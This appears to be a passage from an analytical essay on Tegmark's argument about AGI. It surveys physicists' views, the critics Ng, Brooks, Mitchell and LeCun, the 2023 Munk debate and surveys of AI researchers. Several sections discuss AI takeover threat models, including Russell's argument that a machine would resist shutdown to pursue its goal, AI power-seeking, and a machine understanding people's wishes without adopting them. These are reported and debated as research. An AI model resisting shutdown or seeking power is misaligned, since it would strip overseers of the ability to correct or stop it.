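Smolin (2015), in *Our Concept Of Nature*, expects a long wait for a different reason. He grants that machines can already reason logically, but by a mind he means something that has experiences, and he suspects that building one will require a better physical account of experience. A machine could take control of the world through competence alone, so this delay matters less to Tegmark's argument than it first seems to. Smolin's problem is more serious for the Descendants scenario, where Tegmark requires the successors to be conscious.

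Two of the physicists think the question focuses on the wrong kind of machine. Davies (2015), in *Designed Intelligence (DI)*, expects future minds to grow from genetically modified cells, designed first by humans and then by smarter designed minds, in a runaway process much like Good's intelligence explosion. He sees three possible futures, in which people step aside, enhance themselves but still come second, or merge with the new minds, and he doesn't call any of these a catastrophe. Gleiser (2015), in *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*, suggests that superior intelligence will come from extending human brains, and says we are already transhuman, with our phones, pacemakers and titanium joints.

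Only four of the twelve describe thinking machines as a serious danger. One of them, Mather, doesn't know who would be clever enough to control either the machines or the people who will misuse them. He also comes close to the cosmic part of Tegmark's claim. He writes that machines may be the only way to a galaxy-scale civilisation, and that humans may be the only ones in the Milky Way able to start it, but that we might not survive meeting the minds we make. He doesn't propose any action.

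Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, worries that a powerful computer might get into the internet and treat people as an encumbrance, and he thinks AI already needs guidelines for responsible innovation. Wilczek (2015), in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, is most alarmed by military AI. He argues that its makers will want it to notice threats and fight them well, and that if those values go even slightly wrong, they turn into paranoia and aggression. He asks researchers for restraint because rival armed forces have vast budgets and feel compelled to compete. In a later talk, *Ecology of Intelligence*, he described a coming "crossover" that he thought was fortunately decades, if not centuries, away.

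Aguirre (2015) made the most careful case, in *The Odds On AI*. He put the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. He suspected that matching what evolution did would take nearly as much computation as evolution used. But he expected the first AGI to be "insane", because evolution has spent aeons making human minds stable, whereas researchers would be cobbling together parts that barely worked together. It frustrated him that people dismiss a possible disaster because they expect a different outcome. He wrote that even 99% confidence is not enough when the future of humanity is at stake, and that physicists would never have built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, if it had had a 1% chance of creating a black hole that consumed the world.

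Aguirre's comparison with the collider supports a stronger conclusion than the one he draws. Physicists had compelling arguments that the collider was safe, and without them it should not have run. Aguirre asks for equally good arguments about AGI, and for research to create them if none exist, but he also says that nobody can or should stop the development of AI in general. By the collider's standard, AGI at least should wait until those arguments exist. Tegmark now argues for something like that, though he didn't in 2017.

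The only three physicists in this sample who called for action already had ties to the cause. Aguirre had co-founded Tegmark's institute, Wilczek had signed the 2014 article, and Rees had helped found the Cambridge centre. These ties don't discredit them, since people worried about AI will naturally join such groups.

The table sorts all twelve. Two of them, Krauss (2015) in *What, Me Worry?* and Bousso (2015) in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, made arguments that need more space.

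| Physicist | Are thinking machines possible? | Are they dangerous? | Is there a reason to act now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rees | Yes | Yes | Yes, with guidelines |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | Yes, with safety research |
| Wilczek | Yes | Yes, above all in the military | Yes, with restraint by researchers |
| Mather | Yes | Yes | No view |
| Krauss | Yes | Mostly not | No, ordinary safeguards should do |
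| Rovelli | Yes | No view | No, it is premature |
| Carroll | Yes | No view | No view |
| Davies | Yes | No view | No view |
| Smolin | Yes | No view | No view |
| Dyson | Not in the foreseeable future | No view | No, the question is irrelevant |
| Gleiser | No view | No view | No view |
| Bousso | No view | Leaves it open | No view |
| Number answering yes | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Carroll ends by saying that it will be up to us to use our new abilities wisely, which seems too general to count as a reason to act now. Including him would raise the count to four, and leaving out Wilczek, whose appeal is mainly about weapons, would lower it to two.

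### An argument that the future is short

Bousso, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, is the only one of the twelve to directly challenge the idea of a vast future. He assumes that we are probably typical among all the intelligent beings who will ever live on Earth. A randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of humans. If people or thinking machines survive for many millions of years, we are among the very first, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Bousso concludes that humanity will probably die out within a million years, and that a much longer-lived machine civilisation is extremely unlikely to replace it. He says this reasoning does not show whether AI will cause the extinction.

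The argument does real damage to the figures that longtermists use. Roughly 100 billion people, or 10¹¹, have been born so far. If the total ever reaches 10¹⁴, the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider, then everyone alive today is among the first 0.1%, so Bousso would give it a chance of about 0.1%. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would get 0.001%. Multiplying each chance by the number of lives gives

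0.001 × 10¹⁴ = 0.00001 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹¹.

The chance falls by the same factor as the future grows, so an enormous future adds no more to the expected total than a large one.

Few people should be confident in this, however. Bousso admits that our ancestors ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by the same reasoning, but answers that 99.9% of humans who ever live would be right to make the bet. A standard reply is that a history with more people also gives each of us more chances to exist, which cancels the effect. Philosophers have not settled which way of counting is correct. MacAskill's doubt that we live at the most influential time in history starts from a similar idea and has the same weakness.

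### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss, a theoretical physicist then at Arizona State University, offers the only calculation of a date. He says that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts at current efficiency, which is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. A brain runs on about 10 watts. The ratio is

10¹³ W ÷ 10 W = 10¹².

The amount of calculation computers do per watt had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, closing a gap of about 10¹² (roughly 2⁴⁰) would take 40 doublings, or 120 years, until 2135. Krauss thinks 40 doublings are very unlikely without a fundamental change in how computers work. He concludes that thinking machines will need a very different design and won't compete with conscious minds in the near term.

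The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 10-terawatt figure, for which Krauss gives no source or derivation. If the figure is too high by a factor of a thousand, ten fewer doublings are needed and the wait is 30 years shorter. If it is too high by a factor of a million, the wait is 60 years.

He also assumes that a machine has to be as efficient as a brain before it can compete with one. But a company that could build a mind would accept one that used more than 10 watts. If Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts is right and the machine is given a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, the remaining gap is a factor of 10,000. Closing it would take 13 doublings in efficiency, or about 40 years.

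No AI system today uses anything close to Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. World electricity generation averages about 3.5 terawatts. The International Energy Agency's estimate of the electricity used by all data centres in 2024, including those that handle email and video, works out to an average of about 47 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundredth of Krauss's figure. The largest AI training sites draw around a gigawatt. Running a trained model takes far less. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which can serve a large language model to many people at once, draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly an 80-millionth of Krauss's figure.

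Krauss could reply that these systems may lack the full capability of a human mind, but they already compete with people at much intellectual work, and Tegmark's argument is about what machines can do rather than how closely they match a brain. Krauss was right that brains are remarkably efficient. A rack still uses about 12,000 times as much power as a brain, but this affects the cost of electricity much more than when human-level AI might arrive.

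Krauss's reasons for not worrying don't depend on the calculation. He compares working with an intelligent machine to any other partnership, which we keep only as long as the benefits outweigh the losses. He thinks the case for caution is strongest for the control of nuclear weapons, but that even there redundancy and safeguards could make machines no worse than people. His argument is weak because it assumes that we could end the partnership. Tegmark fears that a machine much more capable than its makers would not let them end it, and Krauss never explains why such a machine would allow this.

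### Whether cosmologists have any authority here

Leonardo Impett thinks the prominence of physicists is a reason for suspicion. In New Left Review he observes that *Life 3.0* has more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about machine learning. He places Tegmark in a line of popularisers that runs from Carl Sagan to Hawking and Rees, and says the people concerned with AI safety largely fit this pattern, along with some wealthy industrialists. He accepts that AI researchers are involved but denies that the movement "emerged organically" among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories.

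The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point more bluntly in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2018). His list of people who fear AI included Rees (whom he called a dear friend), Hawking, and an MIT professor, evidently Tegmark. Brooks said that people might expect an MIT professor to know about AI, but that this one was a professor of physics.

Impett's account is largely right about the publicity. Three of the four scientists who signed the 2014 article were physicists. When Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk all began to warn about AI, Scientific American traced their warnings to an initiative by Tegmark. Readers who took these as independent warnings were overcounting.

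The idea is much older than the campaign and did not come from cosmologists. Impett himself traces it to Good, a wartime codebreaker, and neither Bostrom nor Russell, the fourth signatory in 2014, is a cosmologist. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* picks out 32 of the 2015 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, who are as divided as the physicists. Brooks calls fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", while Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, says that an intelligence explosion can't be ruled out and explains how he would prevent one. This doesn't show that the movement began in machine-learning laboratories, so Impett's narrow claim stands, but it greatly weakens the suggestion that the worry is foreign to the field.

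Tegmark relies on his profession to a limited extent. In a passage from the Edge collection, quoted in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think* (Häggström, 2015), he speaks "as a physicist" when he argues that no physical law rules out smarter machines, a question physicists are qualified to judge. He then answers the charge that people who worry about AI don't understand computers by reporting that a conference of AI researchers laughed at it. This shows that some experts agreed with him, but not how many.

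Physicists can work out what is possible and how large the possibilities are. MIRI, whose own field is computing, lists physics among the subjects that bear on the upper limits of cognitive ability. Cosmologists can also estimate how many galaxies are within reach and how much energy a star gives off, and Tegmark's training helps him most in his chapter on those questions. It gives him no special knowledge of when anyone will build AGI, how fast it would improve or whether it would keep the goals its makers gave it. The Edge answers fit this division well. The physicists mostly agree that thinking machines are possible, which is a question about matter, and they disagree about almost everything else. They disagree even about the far future, since Rees expects machines to dominate it for billions of years and Bousso expects nobody to be there.

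A cosmologist's sense of time may even make it harder to judge the claim. Rees says that people disagree basically about how fast AI will bring change, not about where it leads, and that the more cautious expect the change to take centuries. Futurism's *Eminent Astrophysicist Issues a Dire Warning on AI and Alien Life* quotes him as thinking it quite likely that machines will have taken over "within a few centuries". He considers the difference between decades and centuries tiny next to the billions of years ahead, but it is one of the most important things to know when deciding what research to fund this year. If machines will take over whatever we do, as Rees seems to think, the decisions of the next few decades can affect only which machines they are and how people fare along the way.

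## How AI researchers judged the claim

AI researchers are better placed than cosmologists to judge whether machines will match people in decades or in centuries. Three AI researchers publicly assessed *Life 3.0* around the time it came out, all favourably. Those who rejected Tegmark's claim mostly wrote about superintelligence in general, some of them before the book was published, and they disagreed about where the argument fails.

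### The reviews

Stuart Russell reviewed the book for *Nature* in August 2017. He wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly with the premise" and found the idea that present decisions could settle whether life spreads through the universe "both seductive and overwhelming". He called the book "far from the last word on AI and the future" but a fascinating glimpse of the hard thinking the subject needs, a line that Penguin Random House reprints.

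Russell was not a neutral reviewer. He had signed the 2014 article with Tegmark, and in 2015 he, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the list of research priorities that went out with the Future of Life Institute's open letter. His verdict was therefore predictable, but he didn't get his worries about AI from Tegmark. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, when Tegmark was working on cosmology.

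Haym Hirsh, a computer scientist at Cornell University, reviewed the book for *Science* and called it "original, accessible, and provocative". He recommended it as a companion to two other books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he said analyzed in more detail how AI might get from its present state to AGI and beyond. Hanson, in his review on Overcoming Bias, found few reasons in Tegmark's book for that part of the argument. Bart Selman, also a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote for the jacket that the book would change how people think about AI and the future of humanity, without committing himself to any date or level of risk.

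These verdicts give a misleading picture of the field in 2017. In his *Wall Street Journal* review, Rose reported that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a superintelligence running amok. He thought the idea had gained credence in the previous few years, partly thanks to Tegmark.

### How far away human-level AI is

The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he said he doesn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years people may have settled Mars, and the settlers may be dying of pollution, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years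 away, and he saw no path to it from the software he and his colleagues were writing.

Andrew Ng based his technical argument on machine translation. English-to-Chinese systems had processed nearly all the text that exists in both languages, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that humans learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly new ideas. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that almost all the value of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, still came from examples that people had labelled by hand, and that the supply of these examples limits what deep learning can do. He complained that leaders were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom".

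This was a fair description of AI at the time, but it doesn't support a forecast of centuries. Ng wrote in the same answer that he was excited about unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. That means nobody could rule out one coming soon. One came within a few years, largely through unsupervised learning, since large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text.

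Ng also tended to talk about sentience, saying he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). His doubt, like Smolin's about machine experience, matters little to an argument about what machines can do.

Tegmark, as quoted by Quotewise, called Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars an eloquent version of "the techno-skeptic position". In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. His comparison is closer to the facts, because companies are spending heavily to build AGI. Tegmark's point about lead times also applies, since waiting is safe only for someone confident that AGI will take longer than the safety research, and Ng told Splinter that he didn't know. Ng objects to Tegmark's timing and to the advice to start work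 now, but he doesn't say that machines could never match people.

Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made a longer case about timing in an essay he wrote on 2 September 2017, four days after *Life 3.0* came out. Brooks (2017) says he would never have gone into AI if he didn't believe AGI was possible in principle. But he thinks it is much further away than most pundits say, and that people may not be clever enough to build it. He describes seven mistakes behind bad predictions, several of which apply to anyone who reads news about AI.

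One mistake is to judge a machine by the standards we use for people. Someone who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but had no other information about Frisbees.

Another mistake is to extend a trend without asking what drives it. Brooks noticed that the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers stopped paying for more once a device could hold anyone's whole music collection. He saw even less reason to expect AI to improve on a schedule, since the success of deep learning was a single event that took thirty years and nobody had predicted.

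Brooks also warns against treating future technology as magic. If Isaac Newton were shown an iPhone, he couldn't guess its limits and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says that when he questions what a superintelligence could do, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, a reply that no evidence could refute. This is a valid criticism of much of the writing on the subject, and Tegmark's physical limits don't answer it because they rule out very little.

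To show how far AI had to go, Brooks wrote in the essay that no program in 2017 could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models passed that mark in about five years, and they can also answer his questions about Frisbees. Their progress in programming matters more for Tegmark's argument, because an intelligence explosion requires AI that can write AI. Brooks quotes Arthur C. Clarke's law that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably mistaken, and says he should perhaps be wary of it himself. He also thinks that people most likely underestimate AI's long-run effects, so he and Tegmark disagree more about when AI will matter than about how much it eventually will.

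Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her case on the history of failed AI forecasts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins with the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

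Mitchell blames this cycle on four mistakes:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the Moon.
- They assume that whatever is easy for us is easy for machines, though walking down a crowded street has proved harder to automate than chess.
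- They name programs and tests after human abilities. A system that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have found statistical shortcuts in the questions.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, when much research suggests that human thought depends on having a body.

Mitchell's earlier newspaper article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), put general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away. Her history of bad forecasts is accurate, but it is a reason to distrust forecasts, including hers. One of her examples of optimism is a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That prediction now looks more plausible than "many decades". The point about test names is still good advice, but her point about narrow tasks has a counterexample, because systems trained to predict the next word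 turned out to be able to translate, program and solve mathematical problems.

### Whether people would have warning

On control, Brooks also objects that people who fear a superintelligence imagine it arriving in a world that is otherwise the same as today's. He says films make the same mistake. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. Brooks argues that before anyone builds a machine that wants to get rid of us, there will be merely annoying machines, then "really grumpy" ones, then ones somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the machine people fear. Along the way, people will have adapted both the machines and the world.

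Brooks also thinks that new technology spreads slowly when it involves physical equipment. New factories in 2017 still ran on controllers whose programs imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them. The US Air Force expected bombers built in the early 1960s to keep flying until at least 2040. He concludes that an AI couldn't quietly take over the world's factories to make paper clips, because people will be "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come".

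This is strong evidence against a takeover of industry in a weekend, which doesn't happen even in Tegmark's story. It is weaker evidence about software, which can reach a hundred million users in a few months. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and a company selling a machine whose faults are only annoying may have good commercial reasons to build the next one.

Brooks dismisses research on proving that an AI's goals match ours. He says that large teams working for years can't prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers, so nobody will prove much about a large AI system. This doesn't trouble him, because people lived alongside horses for thousands of years without proving anything about them. But people can control horses, which are stronger than they are, because horses are less intelligent. Tegmark is worried about AI that is more intelligent than people.

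### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and later Meta, objects to a different part of the argument. He expects superintelligence eventually but doesn't think it would want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence is an adaptation that doesn't create a desire to rule any more than horns do. They think people connect intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our ancestors, who were often violent primates. They add that the instinct to survive came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so these systems will pursue whatever goals people set.

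LeCun and Zador draw some of their evidence from other animals. Elephants are among the most intelligent, yet female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. The males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador suspect that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

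Russell answers, in a passage Parlons Futur reproduces, that a machine can have a reason to survive without a survival instinct. A robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Almost any goal would therefore give a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Russell is right that self-preservation needn't come from evolution. But his coffee-fetching robot would resist being switched off only if it could plan ahead, understood that someone might switch it off, and valued fetching the coffee above everything else. A robot whose goal included stopping when told to would not have that reason to resist. LeCun expects engineers to build that kind of robot, while Russell thinks nobody yet knows how to do so reliably for a machine cleverer than its makers. They disagree about how hard this engineering problem is, and comparing AI with elephants can't settle that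 disagreement.

The *Scientific American* article also leaves much of Tegmark's claim unrefuted. LeCun and Zador's worst case is a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots that "remain under our command". Whoever commanded the winning army might keep power for a very long time, which is all Tegmark's argument about control requires.

### Whether a very intelligent machine could have a foolish goal

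Bostrom argues that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", so a superintelligence's only goal might be to make paper clips. LeCun and Zador nearly agree with him, since they say intelligence provides the means and not the goal. Brooks and Mitchell think Bostrom is wrong.

Brooks says that no real program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Mitchell gives a more detailed argument in reply to Russell, who had imagined a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the people. She says Russell is imagining a machine with more flexible intelligence than ours and the speed and precision of a computer, but no common sense. In humans, intelligence and common sense don't seem to be separable in this way. Emotions, desires and social judgement appear to be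 part of what makes people generally intelligent, so she expects a general AI to develop its goals along with its other abilities as it lives among people, and expects common sense to restrain it. She admits that she can't prove this.

She supports the argument by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons do complex calculations all the time, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter guessed that a thinking program might have no better access to the circuits it runs on. He was right about the early language models, which made mistakes in long multiplication while running on chips that perform trillions of operations a second. The barrier he described is real, but a model can get around it by passing the sum to a calculator, as people do,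 and getting the answer back almost at once.

The larger problem is that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a confidence trickster often understands his victim very well. Brooks and Mitchell mostly address whether a machine would learn people's goals, not whether it would adopt or keep them. Their arguments do suggest that an obedient machine is less likely to cause an accident by taking an instruction too literally. But if Mitchell is right that nobody can insert goals into a general intelligence, and that they grow out of its upbringing, then its makers would have less control over what it ends up wanting, and human upbringing has produced many tyrants with excellent social judgement.

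Of the four dissenters, Ng rejects the timing, LeCun rejects only the loss of control, and Brooks and Mitchell reject both the timing and the way people are supposed to lose control. None of them argues that the laws of physics forbid human-level AI, and in these writings none disputes how large the future could be.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton moved towards Tegmark's view. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

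Bengio had been convinced that superhuman AI was a long way off, but after seeing ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, he began to say that it might be 5 to 20 years away. In a comment on a blog post that summer, he said he had been reading a few papers on AI safety for about a decade but had only recently started writing about the subject. So he already knew some of the arguments about control, but now thought they would matter sooner.

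Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His reasons were more technical than Bengio's. He had once guessed that a network would need to be about as large as the brain, with trillions of connections, to understand documents as well as people do. The biggest networks then had only billions, and Mitchell quotes the remark as an example of putting too much faith in hardware. In interviews in 2023 he pointed out that GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion connections, about a hundredth as many as a brain, yet knew far more than any one person. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than ours. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what each learns faster than people can explain things to one another.

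Hinton's reasoning is nearly the reverse of Ng's in 2015. Ng saw that machines read far more than people and learned less from it, and inferred that people have the better method. Both can be right, because people learn from much less data while language models store more facts in fewer connections. Hinton's comparison also slightly understates the brain's efficiency, because the brain uses many of its connections for seeing and moving rather than for remembering facts.

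These changes of mind are some evidence for the claim. Hinton and Bengio are AI researchers, so Brooks's objection that Tegmark comes from another field doesn't apply to them, and both had to accept that their own life's work might be dangerous. But they were reacting to the same few models at about the same time, so their judgments aren't independent. LeCun saw the same models and didn't change his mind. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" a week before he debated the question in public.

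### The Munk Debate

The debate took place on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Mitchell had already opposed Russell on the subject in a Munk Debates podcast.

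The table follows von Wendt's (2023) summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Von Wendt calls himself "heavily biased" towards Tegmark's side, so the table gives one partisan's account of each speaker's views.

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI? | More than 10% | No figure | About as likely as one from an asteroid | Negligible |
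| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important pieces are missing | No |
| Could malicious people use AI to cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, because good people will have better AI | No, it adds little to existing threats |
| Would a superintelligence seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, because people will make it docile | No, because AI has no will of its own |

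Von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to correct this. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

When LeCun compared the danger from AI to that of an asteroid, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at about one in a hundred million and the AI risk at least ten million times higher. Mitchell declined to give a number.

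LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun's main assurance was that nobody will build an unsafe superintelligence. That is a prediction about every developer, and he also wants AI to be open source, which would let far more people modify it. He answered that well-meaning people would have the stronger systems. Like Hanson's hope for a world of many AIs, this answer works only if defence is roughly as easy as attack.

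Mitchell argued that such systems are nowhere in sight and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. She repeated that a superintelligence would not misunderstand what we want. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought Tegmark and Bengio missed a chance to reply that it might understand and not care. Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still ended up closer to Bengio's view, partly because Bengio had argued that people must acknowledge a risk before they can prepare for it. The same commenter admired LeCun for making a concrete prediction, that large language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later, the strongest AI systems are still built around them.

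Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Under the usual rules of such debates, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

The result is very weak evidence even about the people in the hall. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. Even if those who replied were a random sample of the audience, it would take roughly 1,000 replies to distinguish a three-point shift from chance. They probably weren't random, since people with strong feelings are more likely to answer an email. The figures also don't support the claim by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinion. The totals would look the same if a fifth of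 the audience had switched in one direction and slightly fewer in the other.

The motion was vague as well. Someone could reasonably vote for it whether they put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 1% or 90%. Someone could vote against it because they think superintelligence is centuries away, as Mitchell more or less holds, or because they think it will be docile, as LeCun does. A vote on whether to fund safety research might have gone quite differently.

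### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Russell, Bengio and Hinton have since become more worried or at least more active. In October 2025 all three signed a call from Tegmark's institute to prohibit developing superintelligence for now. Russell leads an association for safe and ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence with the support of many governments. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that can explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Russell's argument about a machine told to fetch coffee wouldn't apply to such a system, because it would have no goal to pursue.

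The sceptics have mostly kept their doubts. Ng told start-up founders in 2025 that people overhype AGI. Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well with current methods, a claim that is narrower and easier to test than those he made in 2017. Mitchell lectured at a major AI conference in December 2025 on how to measure what AI systems can do. She wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't take a good performance at face value either.

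LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company. He considers large language models a dead end and wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works. On safety, he and Hinton have moved closer than their public quarrel suggests. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, because he doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine by force. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, and that engineers should build in empathy and submission to humans. He treats this as a matter of design, while Hinton doesn't know whether anyone can do it in time.

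## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Hinton and LeCun drew opposite conclusions from the same progress in AI, and neither speaks for the thousands of researchers who never take part in public debates. Several groups have surveyed those researchers, and the results depend heavily on who responds and how the questions are worded.

### Polls of chosen groups

In *Life 3.0* Tegmark cites polls from two conferences that his institute held, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017. The median guesses for when AGI would arrive fell around the middle of this century. But the institute chose whom to invite, and researchers who think AGI is centuries away have less reason to attend.

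Selection like this can badly distort answers about risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked before the event began, gave a median estimate of 40–60% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar. AI researchers asked a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the audience answered more than two years later and came from a different population.

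A survey of eminent researchers may not represent their views if most of them don't reply. For a survey in 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Müller invited the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 29 replied. Their invitation letter, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had warned that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

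In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and 80 of them answered. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

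The poll doesn't support the headline, because its question was about dates, not threats. The most popular answer also covered any date from 2042 onward, so it grouped people who agreed with the median guess at Tegmark's conferences with people who expected to wait a thousand years. A quarter of the fellows who replied rejected Tegmark's premise outright, a larger share than his conferences would suggest.

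### The surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of much larger surveys. Her team writes to everyone who recently published at certain leading AI venues and whose email address it can find. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round, which covered two machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared that round with those of 2022 and 2023, the last of which covered six venues.

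The main question about timing is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates and average the curves. They report the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

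| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
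| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The dates in the third row are close to those from Tegmark's conferences, so his selective samples don't seem to have skewed his view of timing much. The forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Adding four venues doesn't explain the change, since authors from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample in 2023.

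Other differences are harder to attribute to informed judgement. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the gap between Asia and the other regions had shrunk to 11 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted the dates respondents gave in 2016.

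In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of reaching human level. They put the chance of this happening within 30 years at 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later surveys. Most of them therefore didn't expect the fast takeoff in Tegmark's story, though they didn't dismiss it.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Its results had still not appeared in October 2025.

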